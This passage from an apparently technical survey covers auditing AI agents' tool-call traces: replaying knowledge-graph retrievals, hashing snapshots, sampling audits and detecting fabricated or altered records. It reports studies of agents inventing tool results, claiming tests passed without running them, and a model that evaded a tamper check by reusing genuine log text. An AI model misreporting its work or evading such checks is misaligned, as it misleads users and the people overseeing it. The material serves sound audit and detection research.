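*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses the word even more broadly, to mean recomputing the stored risk assessment and policy behind an agent's action and checking whether either has changed.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that relies on cached responses. It writes every event in a run, including each model or tool request and its response, to an append-only log. The graph in its name is the agent's working state, which the system rebuilds from the log, not a knowledge graph that the agent queries. Pieces of code called behaviours react to new events, call models or tools, and add more events. During a replay, the system looks up a tool's response in the log by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, and a model's response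 by a hash of the whole request.

ActiveGraph has two replay modes. In permissive mode, it loads the recorded events and uses a cached response wherever the request is unchanged. If a programmer has edited a prompt, the request no longer matches the cache, so ActiveGraph makes a new call. In strict mode, it runs the behaviours again, compares each event they produce with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference. For example, a behaviour that reads the computer's clock passes permissive replay but fails strict replay because the time has changed.

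Strict replay is a demanding test of the program. Nakajima's demonstration, which researches three companies for an investor, makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and produces 671 events. Its log is byte-identical every time it runs with recorded responses.

But suppose a faulty tool had returned "Protein Q" in the original Drug A run and the log had recorded that response. In a strict replay, the behaviour would look up what Drug A inhibits, receive "Protein Q" from the cache, and continue as before. Every event would match, because the test compares the program only with its log and never checks the log against the graph. Executing the retrieval on snapshot 12 would return Protein P and expose the error.

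Strict replay can catch some edits made to a log after recording. If somebody changed only a tool's response, the next model request would contain the changed text, its hash would no longer match the recorded one, and the replay would fail. The replay would still pass if they also rewrote the later events consistently.

### Comparing two runs of the same agent

Running the whole agent again tests something different from re-running its recorded retrievals, because the model may choose other calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do it. In a live rerun, the tools query current data, so a difference may come from the agent or the data. In a controlled replay, the experimenter freezes the data or decides in advance how the tools will respond. A fixed list of old responses is not enough, since the agent may make a call it didn't make the first time.

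Two runs can agree at several levels. Applied to a second run of the Drug A agent, Khatchadourian's levels would reveal differences like these:

| What the auditor compares | A difference it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Final decision or answer | The second reply doesn't claim that Drug A treats Disease D |
| Set of tool names | The second run also lists the drug's trials |
| Order of tool names | It lists a protein's diseases before listing what Drug A inhibits |
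| Names and arguments | It makes the same calls in the same order, but about Drug B |
| Names, arguments and results | An identical call returns a different protein |

Khatchadourian measured the first three in 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a transaction alert. In the other, it handled errors in financial data. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which all runs agreed.

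| Model and task | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4, data errors | 64 | 36 | 20 |

Claude Sonnet 4 always used the same tools on the alerts, but often in a different order or a different number of times. On the data errors, its choice of tools varied in almost half the cases. GPT-OSS, by contrast, sometimes reached different decisions after using the same sequence of tools.

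These percentages depend on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, and eight runs with probability 0.43. The Claude models varied more than Qwen and GPT-OSS even though they ran each case only three times, compared with eight for the other two. Some of the agreement on decisions may also be artificial, because the software filled in a default when it couldn't find a decision in the model's output. The logs don't show where it did so.

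The runs in that study lack reliable records of arguments and results. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recorded both in a test of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs per case. This time, agreement was the share of runs that followed the most common pattern for their case. Agreement on decisions was 95.1% for Terra and 94.2% for Sonnet. It fell to 69.4% and 66.9% for the order of tool names, and to 51.5% and 45.0% for the full record of names, arguments and results. The results added no variation of their own, because in this test the same arguments always produced the same result.

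In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the error each time. In the first run, its search for earlier fixes used a slightly different term and found nothing. The other two runs found an entry about 50 earlier cases. Comparing only decisions and tool names would have missed this difference.

To check a recorded result, an auditor has to run the recorded call against the graph again. Rerunning the Drug A agent could easily produce different calls or a different reply even if the first trace was true, and matching results would not show that it was true. In the alerts task, for example, one model made no tool calls in any of its 400 runs, so its tool records agreed perfectly but contained no retrievals.

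### From a match to a conclusion

The argument from a successful replay has four premises:

1. The snapshot that the auditor loads is the one the agent queried.
2. The operation is deterministic, so the same arguments on the same graph always give the same result.
3. The auditor runs the same version of the tool with the same access rights.
4. The comparison ignores only harmless differences.

If these premises hold, each matching entry shows what that call returns on that graph, and any entry that doesn't match is wrong. In practice, the premises matter most after a mismatch, because a broken premise usually makes a correctly recorded trace fail. A comparison that ignores too many differences is more dangerous because it lets a wrong result pass.

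The conclusion is only about what the graph returns. It does not show that the agent made these particular calls, read the results or used them, even if the agent did query snapshot 12. Anyone with access to the snapshot could run the three queries by hand and fill in the same table.

### A graph that changes

Suppose the curators of the example graph publish snapshot 13 a week after the Drug A run, withdrawing the link between Protein P and Disease D because the study behind it failed to replicate. An auditor who replays the trace on the live graph gets an empty result at step 3 and reports a mismatch, although the trace is accurate. The same call matches on snapshot 12. The user may well want to know that the answer is out of date, but the mismatch is not evidence that the trace is wrong.

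Ordinary edits to public graphs have the same effect. *Predicting SPARQL Query Dynamics* (Moya Loustaunau and Hogan, 2021) gives an example using three versions of Wikidata and a query for swimmers' names and countries. On the first version, the query returns Luke Hall with Swaziland. Editors then changed the country's name to Eswatini, so on the second version the query returns Hall with Eswatini. Next they replaced Hall's occupation, "swimmer", with a statement that his sport is swimming. The query looks for an occupation, so on the third version it no longer returns him, even though the graph still records that he swims.

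Changes like these accumulate. *QALD-9-plus* (2022) compares the answers stored with an older set of test questions to the answers returned when the queries were run again. Some answers had changed because countries had new presidents, others because editors had added missing facts or reorganised the data. *CBench* (2021) describes benchmark queries that stopped returning results after DBpedia changed its ontology, the vocabulary of classes and relations it uses to state facts.

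An auditor therefore needs the old snapshot, which may be hard to find. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) identifies the data it queried by the names of the Wikidata files, which include their dates. Wikidata offers such files for only a few months, so anyone repeating the queries later has to ask the first author for a copy. If a model that samples its output extracted the triples from source documents, repeating the extraction may produce a different graph, so it can't replace the old snapshot.

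Reconstructing the data from the trace is worse, because it makes the check circular. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) does this for a legitimate purpose, turning real coding sessions into test tasks. Without copies of the users' original files and software, AI agents infer them from the recorded session, rerun the recorded tool calls, and repair the reconstruction wherever the results differ from the recorded ones. If an auditor rebuilt a graph this way, a false result in the trace would end up in the graph, and the replay would confirm it.

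### Publishing a hash of the snapshot

A hash lets the auditor check that a file is the right one. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. Changing even one triple in a snapshot changes its hash.

The graph's operator exports snapshot 12, computes its hash and publishes the hash where the operator can't later edit it. The order of triples doesn't change the graph but can change the hash, so the export should put them in a fixed order. The software that runs the agent's calls writes the hash into every trace entry. Months later, an auditor can get a copy of the snapshot from anyone and confirm that it is the published file by checking its hash against the published one.

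*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski et al., 2026) applies the idea to document collections that agents read. Each document has a version history, and each version has a SHA-256 hash covering its content, author, time and number. Checkpoints record which versions the collection contained at a given moment. When an agent reads a document, ContextNest logs the version and the current checkpoint, so an auditor can reconstruct what the agent had access to. In a knowledge graph, a hashed snapshot serves as the checkpoint.

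The operator has to publish the hash before anyone disputes an answer. Otherwise, they could edit snapshot 12 to agree with a false trace and publish the hash of the edited file. Someone also has to keep the file, since nobody can recover a graph from its hash.

Even a correct hash only confirms which file the auditor is using. It doesn't show that the agent's calls went to that file, because the software that filled in the snapshot column could have written "12" while querying a live graph. A database that returned its snapshot's hash with every result would make this mistake less likely.

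### Calls that vary on an unchanged graph

Some calls can return different results when re-run on the same snapshot. Suppose a tool lists the drugs that inhibit Protein P but stops after one row. Snapshot 12 contains two such drugs, and SPARQL doesn't specify which comes first unless the query sorts them. The agent's call might return Drug A and the auditor's call Drug B, and both results would be correct.

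Selecting part of a result with LIMIT and OFFSET is not useful unless ORDER BY makes the order predictable, according to draft wording for the query language in *DINSTINCT and LOOSE*, a W3C mailing-list page. In 2011, Bolleman asked the working group to require databases to return results in the same order whenever someone repeats a query on unchanged data. An auditor shouldn't assume that a particular database does this.

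The tool's designer can avoid the problem by sorting on a unique identifier before applying the limit. Sorting by name isn't enough if two drugs share a name. If the agent has already run an unsorted query, the auditor can re-run it without the limit and check that the full list contains every recorded row and that the agent recorded as many rows as the limit allows. "Drug A" passes this test, but a truncated list still can't support an absence claim.

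Similarity search is less predictable. Many agents find an entity by turning the user's words into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and looking for the stored vectors closest to it. Comparing the query with every stored vector is slow, so large systems use approximate methods that examine only some of them. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) lists several reasons the results can vary. HNSW, a common method, makes random choices when it builds its index, and another method divides the vectors into clusters from a random starting point. Processors working in parallel can also add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

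Sulpovar and colleagues tested this with 50 queries on 1,060 documents. Exact selection rules and a keyword search returned the same documents every time. HNSW searches returned different documents across runs for 80% of the queries. The overlap between two results, measured as the number of documents in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.611 and fell to 0.210 in the worst case.

The operator should save the index with the snapshot and publish its hash too, so that an auditor doesn't have to build a new one with different random choices. If the index is gone, the auditor can mark the similarity search as "not checked" and still replay the exact lookups that follow, because each takes a recorded identifier as its argument.

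Software can also depend on unrecorded inputs. When Liu and Lu re-ran the AppWorld code with the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 of the 71 runs reproduced the recorded text, database changes and test scores. When they also reset the random-number generator to the same value before each recorded interaction, 68 runs matched the record. No model ran in either test, so the improvement came from resetting the generator. Graph lookups rarely use random numbers, but a tool that selects "a few example links" might, and its trace entries should include the seed that determines the selection.

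### Tool versions and permissions

A replay can also fail on an accurate trace if the tool has changed. Suppose a new version of the tool in step 2 returns every protein that a drug binds to, where the old one returned only those it inhibits. If the new result includes extra proteins, the auditor would report a mismatch that neither the record nor the graph caused. Each entry should therefore include the tool's version, and the auditor needs a copy of that version.

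The query language can also change. *CBench* mentions old benchmark queries that changes to SPARQL have made invalid. A trace that contains raw queries should state which version of the language they use, such as W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013).

Expired permissions are easy to handle if the database returns an error, because the auditor can mark the entry as "not checked" and ask for access. But if the database silently leaves out rows that the user has no right to see, an auditor with fewer rights than the agent might get an empty list at step 2 and wrongly suspect the record.

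An auditor with more access than the agent can have the opposite problem. Suppose the link between Drug B and Protein P were confidential and the agent had no access to it. A query for the protein's inhibitors would return only Drug A to the agent but both drugs to the auditor. The record would be accurate, but the agent's claim that no other drug in the graph inhibits Protein P would be false. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to know which account the agent used and what that account had access to at the time.

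Copying the database may not restore those permissions. Liu and Lu reconstructed one AppWorld run in two ways, with the same printed text, database contents and test score. They then had a program log out of the current session in each reconstruction and try an earlier login token. The token still worked in one but not in the other, because the software kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, outside the database, and the logout had used a different token in each.

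### Harmless and harmful differences

Comparing results character by character raises false alarms. In Liu and Lu's test with the original settings, 29 runs failed, 25 of them because of text about when a login token would expire. When they let the rest of the code in these 25 runs finish, 24 produced the same final database changes and test scores as the originals, and one gave no usable result. An auditor of graph retrievals could safely ignore such a timestamp.

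In the other four failures, the printed text matched but the phone app's database contained different data, so an auditor who compared only the text would have missed the difference. This matters less for agents that only read from a graph, because their calls don't change it. If an agent can also add triples, the auditor has to run its calls in order and compare the graph after each change.

Comparing the recorded and re-run results requires a rule for order and duplicates. Moya Loustaunau and Hogan treat two results as equal if they contain the same rows the same number of times, in any order. This suits the query for Protein P's inhibitors, where "Drug A, Drug B" and "Drug B, Drug A" mean the same thing. It would be wrong if a query sorted drugs by approval date and the agent claimed that the first drug was the oldest. Discarding duplicates would be wrong if the claim depended on the number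 of rows.

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian removes irrelevant formatting from arguments and results but keeps data types and list order. *Replayable Financial Agents* adds that nobody should discard a field merely to improve an agreement score. The auditor should choose these rules before the replay, because someone who adjusts them after seeing a mismatch can explain away a false result.

Shi and colleagues use a looser comparison, in which a model scores how well each new result agrees with the recorded one, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.9175. Averaging is a sensible way to judge whether a rebuilt coding environment is good enough to use, but an audit has to judge each entry separately. A trace with eleven perfect matches and one completely false result would also average about 0.917, and the false result might be the only evidence for the agent's main claim.

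### Replay in distributed systems

Computer scientists used replay to check records long before LLM agents existed. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed PeerReview to expose faulty or dishonest computers in networks that no single organisation controls, and applied it to a file system, an email system and a system for broadcasting data.

Each computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. The log is tamper-evident, because every entry has a hash that also covers the one before it:

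hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and s, t and c are the entry's sequence number, type and content. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Each computer also signs its latest hash and attaches it to the messages it sends, so if it later rewrites its log, the new log won't match the signed hashes that others already hold.

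Other computers, called witnesses, regularly fetch the log. A witness starts a trusted copy of the software from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares the copy's outputs with the logged ones. The design assumes that a correct computer is deterministic, so any difference proves a fault, and the witness can show that proof to others. Re-running retrievals from a knowledge graph relies on similar premises, with the snapshot corresponding to the saved state and the same tool version to the trusted copy.

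Replaying a log does not check whether the recorded inputs are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The station's software may process the false reading perfectly, so a replay finds nothing wrong, and only another source, such as a nearby station, could reveal the error. Cached replay of an LLM agent has the same weakness because it treats the graph's responses as inputs. Re-running the retrievals checks those responses. The agent's queries are the database's inputs and the retrieved triples are its outputs, so a witness with snapshot 12 can recompute the triples. This does not check whether the triples in the snapshot are true.

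PeerReview also prevents a computer from logging a message it never received, because an entry for an incoming message has to include the sender's signature, which the recipient can't forge. The Drug A trace has no signature from the database, so a replay can confirm that step 2 is correct but not that the agent ran it.

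## Fabricated and altered traces, and which of them re-running exposes

Replaying the Drug A trace confirms its three results, but a trace can also be false because it omits a call, includes one that never took place or records the wrong arguments. The possible causes depend on whether the model or the runtime wrote the trace. A model can make up a call in a declared trace as easily as any other sentence. A false entry in a runtime trace comes from a bug or from someone editing the file. Even when the runtime trace is accurate, the model may misdescribe the run in its reply.

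### Seven kinds of false record

Each row below changes one thing about the Drug A run.

| Kind | What happened | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Call mentioned only in the answer | The agent never looked up Drug A's trials | The reply adds "I looked up Drug A's trials", but the trace has no such call |
| Invented entry, wrong result | The agent never looked up Drug A's trials | A fourth entry: trials of Drug A, Trial T2 |
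| Invented entry, correct result | The agent never looked up Drug A's trials | A fourth entry: trials of Drug A, Trial T1 |
| Changed result | Step 2 returned Protein P | Step 2 reads "Protein Q" |
| Changed argument | In step 2, the agent listed what Drug B inhibits and got Protein P | Step 2 reads "Drug A, Protein P" |
| Result attached to another call | The agent also looked up both drugs' trials and got T1 for Drug A and T2 for Drug B | The trace has T2 for Drug A and T1 for Drug B |
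| Deleted entry | The agent also listed the drugs that inhibit Protein P and got Drug A and Drug B | The trace ends at step 3 |

The invented entries are fabricated because no such call took place. The next three rows describe falsified entries, where the call was real but its recorded argument or result was altered.

The invented entry with Trial T1 makes the claim about that trial look supported and raises the reply's relation support from 0.5 to 0.75. The deletion hides that the agent had already retrieved Drug B when it wrote that no other drug in the graph inhibits Protein P, so it looks to an auditor as if the agent merely didn't check.

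### What each check exposes

An auditor can compare the answer with the trace, re-run the retrievals in the trace, or compare the trace with an independent log of the calls, which the writer of the trace cannot edit.

| Kind | Answer against trace | Replay | Trace against independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call mentioned only in the answer | Exposes it | No entry to re-run | Shows whether the call took place |
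| Invented entry, wrong result | Only if the answer disagrees with it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Invented entry, correct result | No | No | Exposes it |
| Changed result | Only if the answer uses the original result | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Changed argument | Only if the answer uses the original argument | Only if the new argument gives a different result | Exposes it |
| Result attached to another call | Only if the answer uses the original pairing | Exposes it | Exposes it |
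| Deleted entry | Only if the answer relies on the missing call | Only if a later entry depends on it | Exposes it |

All three checks require the trace, which outsiders often can't get. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

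Comparing the answer with the trace finds calls that the reply mentions but the trace lacks. Otherwise, it shows only that the two disagree, not which is wrong. If step 2 of the trace wrongly reads "Protein Q" and the reply correctly names Protein P, an auditor who trusts the trace will mark the claim as unsupported. If a bug changed the result to Protein Q before the model read it, the reply will name Protein Q too, and the comparison will find nothing.

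The comparison also takes careful reading. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) checked coding agents' final reports against their tool-call logs. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed only text searches over the test files and no test run. A person who read the logs for 99 such claims found support for 36, while a language model found support for 66. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected. The sample wasn't random, so these figures don't give a rate of false reports, but they are a reason not to leave this check to a model alone.

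Reading a trace closely for signs of tampering works even less well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered 115 records of coding runs by removing, changing or adding one item in each. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

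Replay exposes a wrong result however it got into the trace. Snapshot 12 returns Trial T1 for Drug A, so the invented entry with T2 and the swapped trials don't match it. "Protein Q" in step 2 also produces a mismatch.

The changed argument in the first table passes the replay because both drugs inhibit Protein P. If the agent had looked up Drug B's trials and the trace named Drug A instead, the entry would read "Drug A, Trial T2" and the replay would expose the change. Accidental matches are most likely for calls that usually return the same result. For example, if most drugs in a graph have no recorded side effects, a side-effect lookup will return an empty list for almost any drug.

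Replay runs only the entries in the trace, so it can't directly reveal a missing one. If someone deletes step 2, step 3 still matches when re-run, but its argument, Protein P, appears neither in the user's question nor in the result of step 1. An auditor who checks where each argument came from will notice the gap, although the model might instead have supplied the protein from memory. If someone deletes the last call, no later entry depends on it, so the trace looks complete.

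An invented entry passes replay if its result is correct, and anyone with a copy of snapshot 12 could write an entry that passes. A model that makes up calls in a declared trace has to guess their results, and on a private graph it will often guess wrong. Replay therefore protects better against calls invented by a model than against entries forged by a person with access to the database.

Comparing an agent's account with the state of its environment can also catch errors that reading the trace misses. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scores verifiers by the share of faulty runs they flag minus the share of clean runs they flag. On runs where the agent's claims conflicted with the final state, two verifiers that could read the whole trace scored −0.27 and −0.94, so they flagged a larger share of clean runs than of faulty ones. Sauron, which checks the agent's actions against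 the final state, scored 0.90.

Comparing the trace with an independent log can reveal both deleted calls, which appear only in the log, and invented entries, which appear only in the trace. Dai and colleagues set their comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs, then detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

The comparison can still miss a fabricated entry that copies a genuine one. In an earlier test, it missed five of 43 fabrications, and three of those five repeated text already in the independent log. When Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to evade them, it succeeded 35 times by reusing a genuine sentence. They then allowed each logged item to match only once, and the model failed in all of its next 50 attempts. An auditor of graph retrievals should likewise pair each trace entry with its own logged call, so that a second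 copy of step 3 has no logged call left to match.

Replay remains useful even with an independent log, because a faulty tool's wrong result would appear in both records.

### Re-running a sample

Replaying three calls takes moments, but an auditor with thousands of traces or slow queries may have to re-run only some of the entries. Suppose a trace has n entries, m of them are false in a way that replay exposes, and the auditor re-runs k entries chosen at random. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(n,k) possible samples, and C(n−m,k) of them contain no false entry. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

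1 − C(n−m,k) ÷ C(n,k)

If two of a trace's 20 entries are false, re-running five chosen at random gives a 45% chance of finding at least one of them, because 8,568 of the 15,504 possible selections miss both. Re-running ten raises the chance to 76%.

| Entries re-run out of 20 | 1 false entry | 2 false entries | 4 false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 96% |
| 16 | 80% | 97% | over 99% |

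Sampling is a poor way to check a short trace. If two of 20 calls are false, an auditor has to re-run 16 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sampling works better on long lists. Terranova and Zhang (2026), in *Pin and Replay, or Refuse*, built a system that updates the results of protein searches when a reference database changes, and checks the update by re-running 299 randomly chosen records. If at least 1% of the records are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, however many records there are.

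But if only one entry in 5,000 is wrong, the same audit misses it about 94% of the time. A clean sample is evidence that false entries are rare, but it doesn't rule them out. An auditor should re-run every entry behind the most important claims and sample the rest.

The formula also assumes that whoever falsified the trace didn't know which entries the auditor would choose. Terranova and Zhang's program uses the same random seed by default, so repeating an audit on an unchanged list draws the same records. This makes the audit reproducible, but repeating it adds no new chance of finding an error, and someone who knows the sample can escape detection by altering only other records.

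In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem when checking whether a scientist trained a neural network as reported. The scientist first commits to a record of the training run. A verifier then picks segments to re-run, using a random value that didn't exist when the scientist committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, k random segments include at least one fabricated segment with probability at least 1 − (1−s)ᵏ. If 10% are fabricated, this gives 41% for five segments and 65% for ten. The figures for the 20-entry trace are slightly higher because the auditor never draws the same entry twice.

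Only false entries that replay can expose count towards m. If both false entries in the 20-entry trace are calls the agent never made, but the recorded results are correct, re-running all 20 will expose neither.

### Reports of calls that never ran

Researchers have measured fabrication mostly in agents' answers, where it means asserting something the agent's tools did not return. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested agents running on 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A rule marked a run as fabricated if the agent had obtained no tool output but its final answer still stated a result or action that could only have come from a tool. Empty answers, placeholders, refusals and statements of intent didn't count.

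Gurram applied the rule to 2,150 runs from an experiment on wrong arguments. In 734 of them, the agent made no tool call. The agent may have refused the task in some of these runs, and a judge model classed 437 of the 734 as fabrications. The rule flagged a fabricated result in 0% of all runs with GPT-4o, 18% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 38.5% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% with Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The judge also flagged 96.4% of the runs that the rule flagged, but the rule missed about a third of the runs that the judge flagged. The rule's percentages are therefore probably too low, though Gurram has not yet checked either method against human labels.

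Much of this fabrication came from the software that ran the agents. In 462 of the 469 no-call runs by proprietary models, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the user received a result that the model had predicted, not retrieved. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs with this software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. The models are also old now, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

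Simulated tools don't seem to explain the fabrication. Gurram gave four OpenAI models 80 other tasks, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The share of confident answers without a successful tool call was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference well within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance. However, one model, GPT-4.1, fabricated less with real tools, by 8.8 points.

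Replay would not have found any of these fabrications, because the fabricated answers were not based on any tool output and there was nothing to re-run. Gurram re-ran all 10,396 successful logged calls to deterministic tools and reproduced every result, except for dates that depend on when a forecast runs. Comparing a fabricated answer with the trace exposes it immediately, but judging it by its plausibility may not. In a sample of 100 runs, at least two of the three human annotators accepted each of eight plausible answers from agents that had executed no tool, because the annotators had only a description of each task to judge by.

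### Truncated results

An agent can also make a false claim after a real call that returned only part of the data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied this by planting faults in 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. Four agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with a planted fault. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and between 18% and 26% for the other three.

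Agents fabricated results most often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool returned a plausible but incomplete or altered result, a case Kaynar and colleagues call partial success. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents without permission to read the data usually said so, but fabricated results in 15.3% of runs.

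Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a tool's result affected fabrication by keeping the fault in the same place and changing only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. They call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned incomplete or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

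They also tested a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with checks written in code. Once an error appeared, the model reviewed each later step and could advise the agent. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated simple totals from the retrieved rows. The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated, was much worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

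The monitor helped much less with partial success, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks alone, the rate was 40.7%. A shortened result contains no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The code checks couldn't catch the problem either, because 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. Instructing agents never to fabricate also failed (the rate was 40%), since an agent that doesn't detect the missing rows won't apply the instruction.

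Re-running a shortened retrieval with the same row limit returns the same rows, so the auditor has to remove the limit to find the missing ones, as with the one-row list of Protein P's inhibitors. If software between the database and the agent shortened the result, the auditor should query the database directly, because the same software may shorten it again.

Truncation does less harm when the agent can see it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that couldn't answer the question. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate of dishonest answers was 0% when the tool reported an error, but reached 45.3% when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. For truncated results it was 3.5%, far below Kaynar and colleagues'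 figure for partial success, probably because the cut came before the requested value and left nothing plausible to report. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%.

The wording of a tool's output can also hide a limit. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an archive search that returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 documents for the year 1920. Another tool's output described a full-text search, but the tool had read only the first million characters of the document, so some words that appeared later looked absent. An agent that read this output could wrongly claim that something was absent, even though it had run a real search.

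Jeffries tested whether three AI verifiers would notice false answers about search coverage, totals and estimated values. Each verifier accepted all 30 answers, giving 90 wrong verdicts out of 90. When the tool's output stated its limits, they rejected the answers all 90 times. In a separate test on answers that agents had written, verifiers rejected every false one only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct, rather than whether the tool output supported it.

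Each trace entry should therefore store any row limit, what the tool searched, and either the total number of matches or a warning that the list is incomplete. An auditor can then reject, without re-running anything, a claim that something is absent if that claim rests on an incomplete list.

### Error and deceit

A false record isn't enough to show that anyone meant to deceive. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although nobody had tampered with it. When the model requested several calls at once, or used an argument that the program didn't accept, the program refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal, leaving a gap that looks to an auditor exactly like a deletion.

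Software can change arguments too. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines calls that change between the agent's request and their execution. In PowerShell, a command-line program, an argument can change if it is empty or contains a space, a backslash or a double quote. A badly written graph tool could similarly mangle a chemical name. The trace would then contain either the name the model sent or the name the database received, and only one would reproduce the result. Gurram's logs avoid the ambiguity by storing both.

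A disagreement between the answer and the trace may mean that the agent corrected an error. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that received a faulty tool result and used a different value without re-running the tool or mentioning the discrepancy. In one such run, the final answer was correct, but nothing in the trace supported its value. An auditor should flag that claim as unsupported, but it would be wrong to call it a deception.

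A model's admission that it made up a claim is weak evidence of what caused the error. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files along with three invented claims, all in the same confident tone. When the user challenged it, the model wrote that it had made the claims up. The user established that the claims were false by checking the source documents. The admission was more text from the same model, produced under pressure from the user.

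Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when coding agents departed from their plans, the agents' final reports tended to resemble the plans more than what the agents had done. The researchers don't treat this as evidence of intent to hide the departures, since a model might just rely on its earlier plan when writing a summary.

An auditor should therefore first report the discrepancy, for example that step 2 reads "Protein Q" while snapshot 12 returns Protein P. Finding the cause takes other evidence, such as the software's error logs and a list of who could edit the trace. If a bug produces the same change in a test run, the auditor has good reason to suspect the software. If the only missing calls are the ones that contradict the agent's answer, deliberate editing becomes more likely.

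## Who writes the trace: signed receipts and missing entries

If a trace includes a call the agent never made but records the correct result, the entry passes replay because the graph does return that result. To detect the invented call, an auditor has to know who wrote the trace, who could have edited it, and whether anyone else recorded the same calls.

### Where a link comes from and what protects it

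In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues give every link in a provenance record an origin, which has one of four values.

| Origin | How the link came to exist | Example from the Drug A run |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software running the agent logged it | Step 2 used the argument "Drug A" |
| Inferred | A person or a model judged it afterwards | An auditor decides that step 2 supports "Drug A inhibits Protein P" |
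| Declared | The agent reported it | The reply cites step 2 as the source of that claim |
| Derived | A program computed it from other links | The agent copied step 3's result into a note and the note into the reply, so a program adds a possible link from the result to the reply |

Anyone with the log can reproduce instrumented links. Inferred links are judgements, so they can be wrong. Declared links are the weakest, since a model can cite a result it didn't use or that doesn't support the claim. A model's stated reason for making a call is also only a declaration.

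Readers of a trace are bad at telling the agent's own words from other evidence. Dai and colleagues had three models read records of coding runs, quote the passages their answers relied on, and label the quotes that rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share of quotes the models labeled this way was 18, 46 and 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check of who had written each passage. The software that writes a trace should therefore store each link's origin so that readers don't have to guess it.

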